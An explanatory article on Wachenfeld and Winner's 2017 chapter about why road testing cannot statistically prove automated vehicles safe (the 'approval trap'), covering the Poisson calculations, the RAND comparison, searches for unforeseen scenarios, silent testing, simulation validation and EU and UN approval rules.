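# Wachenfeld and Winner on the New Role of Road Testing for Automated Vehicles (2017)

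## Why test kilometres cannot prove an automated vehicle safe

Road testing means driving a nearly finished vehicle in ordinary public traffic, with a trained test driver ready to step in. Car makers have long relied on it before putting a new model on sale. For automated vehicles, which drive themselves with no human supervising, demonstrating safety this way would take far more kilometres than any manufacturer can feasibly drive beforehand. Given this limit, Wachenfeld and Winner (2017) ask in *The New Role of Road Testing* how road testing can still contribute to the safety assessment of highly automated vehicles.

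Walther Wachenfeld and Hermann Winner wrote the text at the Institute of Automotive Engineering of the Technical University of Darmstadt. It is chapter 17 of *Automated Driving*, which Daniel Watzenig and Martin Horn edited for Springer, and it builds on their own 2016 chapter, "The Release of Autonomous Vehicles", also by Wachenfeld and Winner. Wachenfeld's doctoral thesis, *How Stochastic can Help to Introduce Automated Driving* (2017), which Winner supervised, contains the fullest account of the mathematics.

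The vehicles in question are at levels 4 and 5 of the automation scale published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. Up to level 2, a human drives or watches the road constantly. A level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, but the human may have to take over when alerted. A level 4 car does not need the human in those conditions, and a level 5 car can drive wherever a human could. Wachenfeld and Winner's main example is a "highway pilot" for the German autobahn.

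### What the driver used to guarantee

A release test for a conventional car has to establish that a person can control the car, not that the car drives well. Test drivers work through a limited set of example situations. If they master these, the manufacturer concludes that any licensed driver will master them too, along with the many situations nobody tested. According to "The Release of Autonomous Vehicles", the manufacturer assumes the driver is reliable without testing this, relying instead on the licensing system, which requires a minimum age, a fitness check, training and two examinations. The same reasoning applies to cruise control and lane keeping, because the driver can override them.

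Even with this shortcut, the test distances are long. Mercedes-Benz completed 36 million test kilometres before it released the E-Class of the W212 series. Testing a single driver assistance system can take up to 2 million kilometres. One reason is that the relevant events are rare. In tests of an emergency braking assistant, the first stage intervened only once every 50,000 to 100,000 km, and the more critical second stage never intervened.

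Without a human driver, results from tested situations no longer justify conclusions about untested ones. A person applying for a licence already has years of experience as a road user, social habits and trained senses, none of which the driving examination measures. Wachenfeld knew of no valid way to test a technical system for these abilities. If nobody can say which situations may safely go untested, the remaining option is to let the vehicle drive and count its accidents.

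### The approval trap

Wachenfeld and Winner use the safety of today's human-driven traffic as their benchmark. They measure it as the average distance between two accidents of a given severity. The second column below gives their figures for German motorways, in millions of kilometres. The other two columns multiply these by three and by ten, factors explained in the calculation that follows.

| Severity | Average distance between accidents | Three times | Ten times |
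|---|---|---|---|
| S3 (fatal) | 660 | 1,980 | 6,600 |
| S2 | 53.2 | 160 | 532 |
| S1 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 125 |
| S0 (lightest) | 7.5 | 22.5 | 75 |

An average is not enough, since accidents do not arrive at even intervals. Wachenfeld and Winner therefore use the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of 0, 1, 2 or more events when independent events occur at a constant average rate:

P(k) = λᵏ · e^(−λ) / k!

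Here k is the number of accidents and λ is the expected number. λ equals the test distance divided by the vehicle's safety performance, which is the average distance it drives between two accidents. Suppose an automated vehicle is twice as safe as human drivers, and both cover two benchmark distances. The expected number of accidents is then one for the automated vehicle and two for the humans. But there is a 37% chance that the automated vehicle has exactly one accident and a 14% chance that the humans have none, so after such a short test the safer vehicle can easily look like the worse one.

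A test result counts as proof only if a vehicle no safer than the benchmark would rarely achieve it. How rarely is set by convention. With an error probability of 5%, such a vehicle would pass by luck in at most one test out of twenty.

The easiest case to calculate is a test with no accident. If λ accidents are expected, the probability of having none is e^(−λ), which falls to 5% when λ is about 3. The vehicle must therefore cover three benchmark distances, or about 2 billion km of motorway, without a fatal accident. A safe vehicle will usually fail this test. If it is as good as human drivers, it passes in 5% of cases, and if it is twice as good, in 22%. For an even chance of passing, it must be 4.3 times as good.

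Wachenfeld and Winner's best-known figure is for a longer test, which can tolerate some accidents. A vehicle twice as safe as today's traffic needs about ten benchmark distances, or 6.6 billion km, to have a 50% chance of proving at 5% error that it is safer. Over that distance, we would expect ten fatal accidents at the benchmark rate and five at the vehicle's own rate. Five accidents would be slightly too many to prove the vehicle safer, because human drivers would have five or fewer with a probability of 6.7%. Four would be few enough, since the corresponding probability is 2.9%. The vehicle has a 44% chance of having four or fewer, so the 50% figure is slightly too high at exactly ten benchmark distances. Four accidents are few enough from 9.2 benchmark distances (6.0 billion km) onwards, and five from 10.5 (6.9 billion km). The practical conclusion is the same for both distances.

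A hundred cars driving day and night at 100 km/h would need about 75 years to cover 6.6 billion km, which is more than 180 times the distance driven in the E-Class programme. A safe vehicle may exist, but there is no economical way to prove that it is safe. Wachenfeld and Winner call this the approval trap, an idea that goes back to papers Winner wrote with other colleagues in 2009 and 2011. The calculation assumes that the vehicle must do better than human drivers. This is stricter than what they require for passengers, who may knowingly accept a higher risk, but not stricter than what they require for society.

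A large manufacturer might manage to drive far enough to count lighter accidents instead. Ten benchmark distances for the lightest category come to 75 million km, roughly twice what Mercedes-Benz drove for the E-Class. But the result would be weak evidence about deaths, because automation may change the mix of accidents. "The Release of Autonomous Vehicles" considers a case in which serious accidents become rarer while minor ones increase. The opposite is just as conceivable, and a good record in minor collisions would then hide the rise in serious ones.

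The test distance required also depends on the type of road. On all German roads together, the average distance between two fatal accidents was 210 million km in 2012, so ten benchmark distances come to 2.1 billion km. Proving an improvement on the motorway takes about three times that distance because people drive so safely there, even though the motorway is in many respects a simpler place to drive.

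### Why the RAND figures differ

Kalra and Paddock (2016) came to the same conclusion in *Driving to safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute. It is probably the most cited study on the question, and people often quote its figures of 275 million, 5 billion, 8.8 billion and 11 billion miles without the assumptions behind them.

The American figure of 275 million miles (about 440 million km) is also for a test without accidents at 5% error, and it also equals three times the benchmark distance. Only the benchmark differs. Kalra and Paddock use the 2013 rate for all motor vehicles, including motorcycles, on all American roads, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That is one death every 148 million km, compared with one fatal accident every 660 million km on the autobahn.

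Kalra and Paddock's figures of 5 and 11 billion miles assume a car 20% safer than human drivers, whereas Wachenfeld and Winner assume one twice as safe. A small advantage is much harder to detect. The car needs 5 billion miles, or 54 benchmark distances instead of ten, for an even chance of proving that it is safer, and 11 billion miles for an 80% chance. On the autobahn, 54 benchmark distances would be about 36 billion km. If the car were only 5% safer, the American figure would rise to 215 billion miles, which Kalra and Paddock find almost ludicrous. Their separate figure of 8.8 billion miles is how far a fleet must drive before one can estimate its death rate to within 20%.

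The two studies also calculate differently. Kalra and Paddock approximate the Poisson distribution with the normal distribution, but only when they expect more than 30 failures. Their example of a car that is 20% safer qualifies, with about 43 expected deaths over 5 billion miles. Wachenfeld and Winner consider a car that is twice as safe. The normal approximation would require only 5.4 benchmark distances for it, but fewer than three deaths would be expected over that distance, too few for the approximation. An exact Poisson calculation gives about a 25% chance of proof at that distance, not 50%, so Wachenfeld and Winner's figure of ten benchmark distances is the better guide for this case.

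Kalra and Paddock consider their own figures optimistic because they treat the human benchmark as a known number, although a single year's statistics only estimate it and many crashes go unreported. Human driving also keeps getting safer. The American rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a test that takes decades would compare the vehicle with an outdated benchmark. At the time of the study, Google's fleet of 55 self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in six years.

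### What the count takes for granted

All of this assumes that accidents follow a Poisson distribution. Wachenfeld derives the distribution by cutting a journey into short pieces, say one metre long, each of which either contains an accident or does not. As the pieces become very numerous and the probability of an accident in each becomes very small, the number of accidents approaches a Poisson distribution, provided that the probability does not depend on a piece's location and that the pieces do not influence one another. Neither condition holds strictly on real roads.

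The assumption of a constant rate is not strictly true, because some junctions and some hours of the day are more dangerous than others. This is a limited problem, since independent Poisson processes with different rates still add up to a Poisson process. However, the tester must ensure that the mixture of roads, weather and traffic matches later use. If a car is tested only on dry motorways in daylight, the count may still follow a Poisson distribution, but it will not measure the rate to expect in later use.

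Independence is harder to justify. The cars in a test fleet share their software, so one fault can show up in several of them in the same fog. If fatal accidents always came in pairs, with the average rate unchanged, a test without accidents would need six benchmark distances instead of three. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) deals with the case where a fleet has driven millions of miles but the assessor is not sure that each mile is an independent trial.

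Wachenfeld assumes that the vehicle does not change over time, at least for its first introduction. The 2017 chapter mentions only briefly that changes would require the manufacturer to drive the affected kilometres again. Pütz, Zlocki and colleagues expect a functional change to require repeating the whole test. They write this in *Database Approach for the Sign-Off Process of Highly Automated Vehicles*, a paper for PEGASUS, a German research project on the release of automated driving functions.

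Who is right depends on whether the developer can show what a change did not affect. For conventional software, that is sometimes possible. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that the behaviour of machine-learning components is so hard to explain that data from an earlier version probably cannot support a claim about the new one. If so, a manufacturer that updates such software every month would have to restart its test driving every month. In one month, a hundred cars driving around the clock at 100 km/h cover about one hundredth of a single benchmark distance.

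However, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, describe a case in which a constant accident rate remains a fair first approximation despite software updates. If a simple safety subsystem without machine learning catches most of the dangerous errors, for instance by stopping the car, it may keep the overall accident rate steady while the rest of the software changes. They add that these changes also affect which errors the subsystem has to catch. They treat the accident rate as a new unknown after a new software architecture, a thorough retraining or a move to another country.

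Some models instead use a rate that falls as developers correct faults. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) warn against trusting such models in advance, especially for highly reliable software, which produces few failures to estimate a trend from. They too accept the constant rate as a useful approximation in practice.

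The most promising objection to the approval trap is that the assessor may already have evidence of the car's safety before the test begins. The calculations of Wachenfeld and Winner and of Kalra and Paddock do not count such evidence. The 2020 paper proposes a cautious form of Bayesian statistics, which starts from a stated degree of confidence and updates it with the test results, using the least favourable assumption wherever knowledge is missing. This can shorten the test. Someone who is already 90% confident that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only about 500 million accident-free kilometres on the autobahn to be 95% confident that it is safer than they are. (This confidence is a degree of belief, which differs from a 5% error probability.) With an initial confidence of 50%, the distance is back at about 2 billion km. Even 500 million km is almost fourteen times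 the distance of the E-Class programme, and the developer would need design checks and simulation to justify the high initial confidence. Somebody would also have to establish that those checks and simulations can be trusted.

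## Finding situations that nobody foresaw

Design checks and simulations cover only the situations that somebody thought to include. Public traffic also produces situations that nobody foresaw, and a single drive can reveal one, even if the total test distance is far too short to draw any conclusions about the accident rate. How useful road testing is for this purpose depends on how such situations arise and how many there are.

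### What testers can and cannot choose

Wachenfeld and Winner describe a traffic situation as a combination of parameters, such as the width of a lane, the position of another car or how hard that car brakes. They sort these parameters by how easily a tester can seek them out. Fixed objects depend on the route, so a tester who needs a certain type of tunnel plans a drive through one. Light, weather and season depend on the time. Testers can partly choose traffic density by combining route and time, because the habits of many people even out, which makes the evening rush predictable even though no single commuter is.

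A driver may overlook an obstacle or glance at a phone on any road at any hour, so testers cannot find such behaviour by choosing where and when to drive. They cannot hire actors to do it either, because people who know about the test behave artificially, especially when they react to the test vehicle. Rare combinations of circumstances therefore come up only by chance, and the chance grows with the distance driven. Far more combinations matter for an automated vehicle than for a conventional one, because the automated vehicle's decisions constantly depend on the vehicles around it.

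In their conclusion, Wachenfeld and Winner give road testing only two jobs, checking the methods that replace it and supporting a cautious introduction of automated vehicles. They do not list the search for unknown situations, but the need for it follows from their account of chance combinations. It also follows from a question they ask about checking test tools on a fixed number of cases: "who can tell whether the selection met the necessary situations?" The people who made the selection can tell only by comparing it with traffic that nobody selected.

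### How the search became an explicit task

The first version of the international standard ISO 21448 appeared two years after the chapter. It covers dangers that arise even when nothing in the car is broken, for instance because the software fails to recognise an unusual object. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, the standard classifies scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not hazardous. Developers should make the group of unknown and hazardous scenarios as small as possible. The standard is original, according to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), because it addresses this group explicitly.

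Developers have to evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that they must use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough. This requirement brings back part of the approval trap. The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk.

Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and Michael Wagner of the company Edge Case Research include surprises in the safety argument. In *Toward a framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2018) separate several questions that a test campaign tends to mix, including whether the automation works correctly and whether the test scenarios are sufficient. A situation missing from the scenarios is relevant to the second question even if the car handles it perfectly. In *Positive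 Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) link measurements from the road to the safety case, the structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough. They treat an unexpected near miss as evidence of a gap in that argument and want developers to respond to it without waiting for a crash.

Koopman, Hierons, Khastgir and colleagues (2019) go further in *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads*, a report for the British company Five AI. They say the main reason for test driving and gathering data on the road is to close such gaps. They list what to look for, including vandalised road markings, signs put up for a single event, and map data that looks correct but misleads. Each confirmed discovery should lead to a new requirement, a more faithful simulation or a new test case.

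Others expect less from road testing. In the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020), Simon Burton of the supplier Bosch argues that some vehicle tests will always be necessary, because simulation and analysis can show how a system reacts to known triggers of failure but are less suited to unknown ones. Yet he expects real-world tests to find mainly problems that occur often or that emerge when all components work together. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Li, Sifakis and colleagues also consider ordinary road driving necessary but ineffective at covering rare incidents.

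### Why many discoveries do not mean that few remain

Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 kinds of situation are dangerous for a certain vehicle, and each occurs on average once per 100 million km. Together they occur once per 100,000 km. In a test of 10 million km, the expected number of encounters with any one kind is 0.1, so the probability of meeting it at least once is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%. The test fleet would meet only about 95 of the 1,000 kinds.

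If the engineers correct all 95 and introduce no new faults, the other 905 kinds together will still occur about once per 110,000 km. The average distance between dangerous situations will have grown by only about 10%, although removing 95 dangers from every car they will sell is still well worth doing.

The test record shows signs of this. Of the fleet's roughly 100 dangerous encounters, about 90 are of a kind that appears only once in the whole test. A statistical rule that I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to Alan Turing, uses this share to estimate the probability that the next encounter will be of a new kind. The estimate of about 90% is correct here, since 905 of the 1,000 kinds are still unseen. Repeated encounters with the same few kinds would be much more reassuring than many encounters with new ones. However, the rule works only for encounters that engineers recognise as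 dangerous.

How much additional test driving helps depends on how many kinds of unsafe surprise there are. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, shows this with two hypothetical cases. In both, a vehicle initially meets one unsafe surprise per million miles. In the first, there are 100 kinds, each occurring once per 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, the developer has seen each kind about ten times and can, with luck, fix them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. The same billion miles reveal 1% of them, and fixing these increases the average distance between surprises to only 1.01 million miles.

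A short test usually cannot distinguish the two cases. Over 10 million miles, either vehicle encounters about ten surprises, and even with only 100 kinds there is a 63% chance that no kind appears twice. Koopman suspects that real traffic resembles the second case, with a "heavy tail" of a great many very rare events, but puts a question mark after the term. Koopman and Wagner warn that if this suspicion is right, finding enough of the unknown hazards may cost more than any developer can pay.

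It is also optimistic to assume that every correction works. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, note that a repair can introduce a new fault. They add that surprises may arrive together. On Halloween, for example, people in costume could confuse a whole fleet on the same evening, before anyone has time to correct the software.

### How complete is a collection of scenarios?

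Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, calculated how many scenarios a collection needs to count as complete. They extracted three-second scenes, each with one car and up to eight neighbours, from drone recordings of German motorways in the public highD dataset. A neural network sorted the scenes into 64, 128 or 253 categories.

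They then added an imaginary category with a chosen frequency to allow for situations nobody had foreseen. A computer drew scenes at random until every category, including the imaginary one, had appeared at least once. The table gives the number of scenes that was enough in 95% of the simulations.

| Frequency of the imaginary category | 64 categories | 128 categories | 253 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
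| 1 in 1,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

The last row stays close to 300,000, or three times 100,000, for the same reason that the accident-free test takes three benchmark distances. The first row depends more on how categories are defined. Finer sorting creates categories that are themselves rarer than 1 in 1,000, and a complete collection must include those too, so the requirement rises ninefold even though the traffic is the same. The 9,841 scenes used to train the network would be enough for 64 categories but only about a third of what 128 categories require. Roßberg and colleagues found no reliable measure for choosing the right number of categories.

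Their figures are approximate, because they could run only 100,000 simulations and their own precision formula required trillions. They also balanced the data so that changing lanes to the left, changing to the right and staying in lane were about equally common, which is not how people drive. Even if the figures are accurate, the method has not reached situations nearly as rare as the rarest dangers. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 83 m in a three-second scene, so one scene in 100,000 corresponds to one every 8,300 km. The dangerous kinds of situation in the invented example are 12,000 times rarer.

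Programs that search for collisions in simulation also produce very different counts. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) reports 12 to 14 types of collision per run, compared with 11 for an earlier method. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which uses language models to devise the scenarios, reports about 404 distinct patterns, or scenario "fingerprints", per run. On average, 90% of the scenarios it ran produced a new fingerprint, so the search was still far from finding them all at that level of detail. The two totals count different things, so they are not comparable, and neither indicates how many dangers exist on real roads.

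A fixed grid makes completeness easy to measure, but only for the categories it defines. *AXE* (2026), an entry in a simulated driving challenge, divides driving clips into 240 cells according to how the car accelerates, how it moves sideways and what is around it. It then finds cells with few clips in one dataset and fills them from another. The grid groups heavy trucks, pushchairs, trains and animals together as "other objects", so a cell can be full without containing any animals.

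Careful sampling has a similar limit. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* (2026) describes a study in which a relatively small number of test cases could measure a vehicle's performance across a wide variety of traffic conditions. This could greatly reduce testing, but a sample cannot include a kind of situation that is missing from the data used to create it.

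Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, conclude that experts cannot guarantee a complete set of scenarios, even with systematic methods. Using recorded data means assuming that everything relevant appears in it. A set that was complete when compiled may also be incomplete by the time the vehicle goes on sale, because new types of vehicle have appeared, traffic rules have changed or human drivers have adapted to automated cars.

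### Finding more per test kilometre

The invented example assumes that the test fleet drives through ordinary traffic without looking for anything in particular. A manufacturer can reply that its own testing is more targeted. Glauner, Blumenstock and Haueis describe one way to do this in *Effiziente Felderprobung von Fahrerassistenzsystemen* (2012), a workshop paper on driver assistance that Wachenfeld and Winner cite. They suggest monitoring the events on a test drive, judging which were relevant and planning later routes accordingly. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) proposes a current version for recording data in cities, which identifies scenarios that existing datasets lack and then uses OpenStreetMap, a free online map, to choose places to record them.

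If directed routes made every kind of situation in the invented example ten times as frequent, the same 10 million km would reveal about 632 kinds instead of 95. The remaining 368 together would occur about once per 270,000 km of ordinary driving. A map can help planners route the car through more tunnels, but it can't show where a driver will look at a phone. Busy roads still help somewhat with finding distracted drivers, because the car meets more drivers per kilometre. Directed routes also don't reflect the normal mix of roads and traffic, so the kilometres driven on them are a poor basis for estimating the accident rate.

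Customer cars can cover far more distance. Koopman, Kane and Black note that simulation does not reduce the distance needed to observe rare events but allows ordinary cars to collect much of the data. A million cars each driving 10,000 km a year would cover 10 billion km and meet each of the 1,000 invented kinds of situation about 100 times. Using customer cars is the best answer to the example, provided that the tail is not too heavy. In Koopman's case of 100,000 kinds, the cars would meet only about 6% of them over the same distance.

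Somebody must also find the few important seconds in all that footage. *Asleep at the Wheel* (2026) tested a score meant to pick out unusual scenes without labelled examples. Within a single dataset, the score did no better than chance. It looked strong across several datasets only because it had learned to tell them apart. A classifier trained on labelled examples found a clear signal in the same video data. But labels come from people who have already decided what is worth reviewing, so labels help less with something entirely new.

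Some situations are also missing from the data because human drivers avoid them. Koopman, Kane and Black imagine an emergency braking system that copes badly with obstacles in tight curves. If people habitually slow down there, years of customer data may never reveal the problem, but an automated vehicle that takes the curve faster will expose the weakness. Human-driven cars can't show how people treat a vehicle with no driver. Koopman and colleagues' list for Five AI includes both the changes in traffic that the automated vehicle causes and deliberate attempts to interfere with it. A developer can discover these only by putting the automated vehicle on the road.

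## Checking simulations and other substitutes against real driving

Road testing is slow and expensive, so developers do much of their testing with substitutes. Wachenfeld and Winner arrange these in a grid according to whether the vehicle and its environment are each virtual, artificial or real. For example, a pedestrian who behaves as usual is real. A dummy or a pedestrian who knows about the test is artificial, and a pedestrian who exists only in software is virtual.

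As the vehicle and environment become more real, test results become more valid, and as both become more virtual, testing becomes cheaper. The common tools range from fully real to fully virtual.

| Test tool | Vehicle | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Software in the loop | Driving software on an ordinary computer | Simulated |
| Hardware in the loop | Real components, the rest simulated | Simulated |
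| Vehicle in the loop | Real car on a test bed or track | Partly simulated |
| Test track | Real car | Staged, with dummies or instructed drivers |
| Road testing | Real car | Ordinary traffic |

Developers can run many software tests at once and faster than real time, if they have the computing power. They can also repeat a dangerous situation as often as they like without endangering anyone.

### Silent testing

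One substitute, silent testing, runs the automation in a car while a person drives it in ordinary traffic. The Darmstadt version is called Virtual Assessment of Automation in Field Operation, or VAAFO. The car carries hardware that perceives and interprets the traffic as the automated vehicle would. The automation uses this information to decide whether it would brake, steer or accelerate, and a simulation calculates where those decisions would have taken the car. Software then assesses whether the result would have been dangerous.

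The automation has no access to the brakes or steering, so the test adds no risk to the trip. In principle, anyone with a driving licence can carry it out.

Wang's Darmstadt doctoral thesis, *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation* (2021), which Winner examined, developed the method and tried it in simulations and real-world tests. An earlier automated system can drive in place of the human. Triggers, backed by an index of how critical a situation is, select the scenes worth examining. A ring buffer, a memory that continually overwrites its oldest data, lets the car keep the data from around each trigger without storing the whole trip.

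The difficulty begins when the virtual car and the real one are no longer in the same position. If the human driver brakes gently, at 1 m/s², to let a lorry merge, while the automation would have kept its speed, the virtual car is half a metre ahead after one second, 12.5 m after five seconds and 50 m after ten. The sensors still measure from the real car's position, so Wang converts the measurements to the virtual car's position. Two further settings are how long each virtual car runs and how often a new one starts.

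Converting positions does not change how other people behaved. The lorry driver pulled out because the real car made room. In the simulation, the lorry may hit the faster virtual car, although a real lorry driver might have waited. The error can also hide a danger. If the automation would have braked hard for a shadow, the recording cannot show whether the driver behind would have stopped in time, because that driver saw no brake lights. Developers can replace the recorded drivers with simulated ones, but then they have to check those too.

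A short lifetime limits the error. With a lifetime of two seconds, the gap in the example never exceeds 2 m. But many lane changes take longer than that, so the test would not show how they end. Silent testing is therefore better for checking what the automation perceives and how it first reacts than for checking manoeuvres that depend on other drivers' cooperation.

### Why the substitutes need real kilometres

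Every substitute for real driving simplifies it. Simulations replace traffic and sensors with models, silent testing records how other road users react to a different car, and planned test routes leave out kilometres judged irrelevant. Wachenfeld and Winner argue that these simplifications may not hold for the vehicle under test, and that developers need real driving to find out. Checking the simplifications is the first of two new jobs they give road testing.

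A developer can check a simulation by recording a real drive, rebuilding it in the simulation and comparing the two. Comparing only average error rates can hide important differences. Suppose, as an invented example, that a real camera and its simulated copy both miss a pedestrian in 1% of images, but the simulated camera's misses occur at random while the real camera's occur in runs, when the sun is low. If the car needs to see the pedestrian in at least one of three successive images, the simulated camera fails once in a million cases and the real one about once in a hundred. Drives into a low sun would reveal this difference, but only if the developer compares runs of images and not just the average.

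Someone also has to choose which drives to compare. A hand-picked selection may miss important situations, which is the coverage problem again, and a random sample of ordinary traffic would have to be so large that the approval trap returns. To show at the 5% significance level that the simulation overlooks a fatal danger less than once per 660 million km, the developer would have to compare it with about 2 billion km of real driving and find no such oversight.

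### Does checking the tools save any driving?

The kilometres for checking a tool can come from vehicles other than the one under test, which makes them much easier to collect. The million customer cars from the earlier example, if suitably equipped, would cover 2 billion km in about ten weeks. Their data could show how people change lanes or how a radar responds to rain, but not how the new automation behaves when it is in control.

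Developers can also check some models separately. Wachenfeld and Winner give the example of traffic models and radar models, whose properties are independent of each other. If there were 200 traffic patterns and 50 radar conditions, developers would need 250 separate checks, instead of 10,000 to cover every combination. They can't split up tests of the automated vehicle itself this way, because the effect of a sensor error depends on the surrounding traffic. Even the models can't be separated perfectly, since a row of lorries is a traffic pattern that also produces stray radar reflections.

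A simulation needs a model of other drivers, which a road test does not, and somebody must show that the model is realistic enough. Replacing more of the real world reduces how far developers have to drive the vehicle itself, but it gives them more models to validate. Wachenfeld and Winner had seen no proof that this trade-off saves any kilometres overall for the first vehicle.

Wachenfeld and Winner are more hopeful about later versions, for which the effort might fall by orders of magnitude. If validating the tools cost one and a half times as much as a full road test, and each version then cost only 1% of a road test, the total would be lower than for road testing from the second version on. After 17 versions, it would be about a tenth of the cost of 17 road tests. This assumes that the tools remain valid. A new type of radar, or a country where people drive differently, would require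 repeating some of the work. The later savings also wouldn't help the first vehicle out of the approval trap, because validating the tools would cost more than the road test that is already unaffordable.

Wachenfeld and Winner's precedent for using simulation in place of physical tests is electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding. A manufacturer tests one master car physically, checks a simulation against the measurements and then uses the simulation to approve variants of the car. This works because the problem is narrow. The test is a prescribed steering manoeuvre on an empty track, and the variants differ in measurable properties such as weight and wheelbase. The outcome depends on the car's motion, which engineers can calculate well.

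The same approach should work for an automated vehicle's braking and steering. It is poorly suited to the vehicle's decisions, because no single manoeuvre represents traffic and no master car can show how other people will behave. The effect of a small software change on those decisions can also be harder to predict than the effect of a longer wheelbase.

### What passed scenarios say about the remaining risk

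Even with a perfect simulation, a manufacturer has to turn a list of passed scenarios into a statement about risk. In their 2025 paper on scenario-based testing, Zhao and colleagues propose measuring the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random from the traffic the vehicle will meet. For scenarios sorted into groups, this is

θ = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + …

where p is a group's share of real traffic and f is the vehicle's probability of failure within the group.

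Suppose that 99.9% of scenarios are routine and the vehicle fails in one in 10 million of them, while 0.1% are hazardous and it fails in one in 1,000 of those. Overall, it fails in about 1.1 of every million scenarios. If hazardous scenarios actually make up 0.2% of traffic, that rises to 2.1 per million, even though the test results are the same. Testing every group of scenarios on a list therefore does not reveal the remaining risk unless we also know how common each group is. These shares have to come from real traffic, and ordinary cars can usefully record them.

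An inaccurate simulation adds to the risk. If it wrongly passes the vehicle in one in 500 hazardous scenarios, the true failure probability in such scenarios is three in 1,000 instead of one, and the overall figure rises to 3.1 per million. Testers could rule out an error this large by running about 1,500 randomly chosen hazardous scenarios with a real car and finding no wrong passes. That many runs would be manageable on a test track, which is the best argument that substitutes can save effort.

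Testing effort falls by less when the goal is to prevent deaths. If hazardous scenarios occur once per 1,000 km and account for all fatal accidents, matching the autobahn benchmark means at most one fatal failure in 660,000 such scenarios. Confirming this at 5% error takes about 2 million real runs without a fatal failure. At one run every five minutes, day and night, this would take 19 years on a single track. The runs would also have to reflect the hazards of real traffic, including hazards nobody has listed.

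Testers who choose difficult scenarios may still miss the faults that matter most. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure once in 5,000 years of operation, on average. Correcting many such faults may improve safety less than correcting a few that cause failures often, which ordinary driving tends to reveal first. In Zhao and colleagues' own models, neither scenario-based nor distance-based testing is always better.

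They also see a lack of rigorous methods for measuring how faithful a simulation is and for converting that into a level of risk, and they offer a formal measure as a first step. Eight years after the Darmstadt chapter, Wachenfeld and Winner's doubt about a net saving still has a sound basis, at least where a manufacturer wants to make a statistical claim about the whole vehicle.

### What EU and UN rules now require

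Regulators have set approval rules without waiting for a statistical solution. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), in force since September 2022, governs the approval of fully automated driving systems in the EU. It covers vehicles in a predefined area, vehicles on a fixed route and automated valet parking. If a car also has a manual mode, it may switch between driver and automation only at a standstill, so a highway pilot that takes over while the car is moving would not qualify.

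The manufacturer must show that the system does not increase risk compared with human driving, both overall and in each relevant scenario. The European Commission suggests an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Demonstrating this through test driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for a hundred cars driving around the clock, so in practice the approval has to rest on other evidence.

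Simulation can provide some of that evidence but not all of it. The approval authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, where they apply to the vehicle's intended use. On the track, these include lane keeping for at least five minutes, sudden cut-ins and obstacles that appear when the car ahead swerves. On the road, they include junctions, roundabouts, roadworks and parking. The list prescribes situations but no minimum distance, so these road tests are spot checks that provide little evidence about the accident rate.

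A manufacturer that uses simulation must write a "simulation handbook" describing the simulation's assumptions, underlying data and known limits. The manufacturer must also compare simulated results with real ones, such as how often a sensor detects an object or when the car begins to brake, and add safety margins where the results are uncertain. The authority reviews these documents and may run its own physical tests.

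The manufacturer must also choose enough comparison scenarios to ensure that the simulation behaves the same way in scenarios outside the selection. Wachenfeld and Winner described this coverage problem, and the rules largely leave the manufacturer to solve it. The rules let the manufacturer validate parts of the simulation separately and reuse results from earlier assessments. Both provisions are consistent with the hope that later versions will cost less.

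After approval, manufacturers must report safety-critical events without delay, including collisions that injure someone while the automation is driving. Every year, they must also show that performance on the road is consistent with the assessment made before the vehicle went on sale. Customers' journeys therefore also test the simulation, although by then any error in it affects the public.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) left these rules on physical tests, simulation and reporting unchanged. Since March 2026, it has added tests for valet parking and, for that use only, begun to lift the limit on vehicle numbers.

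The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The two texts are UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and a Global Technical Regulation, under a 1998 agreement. Under the proposal for the second text, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must combine virtual, track and real-world tests, present a safety case and monitor vehicles after release.

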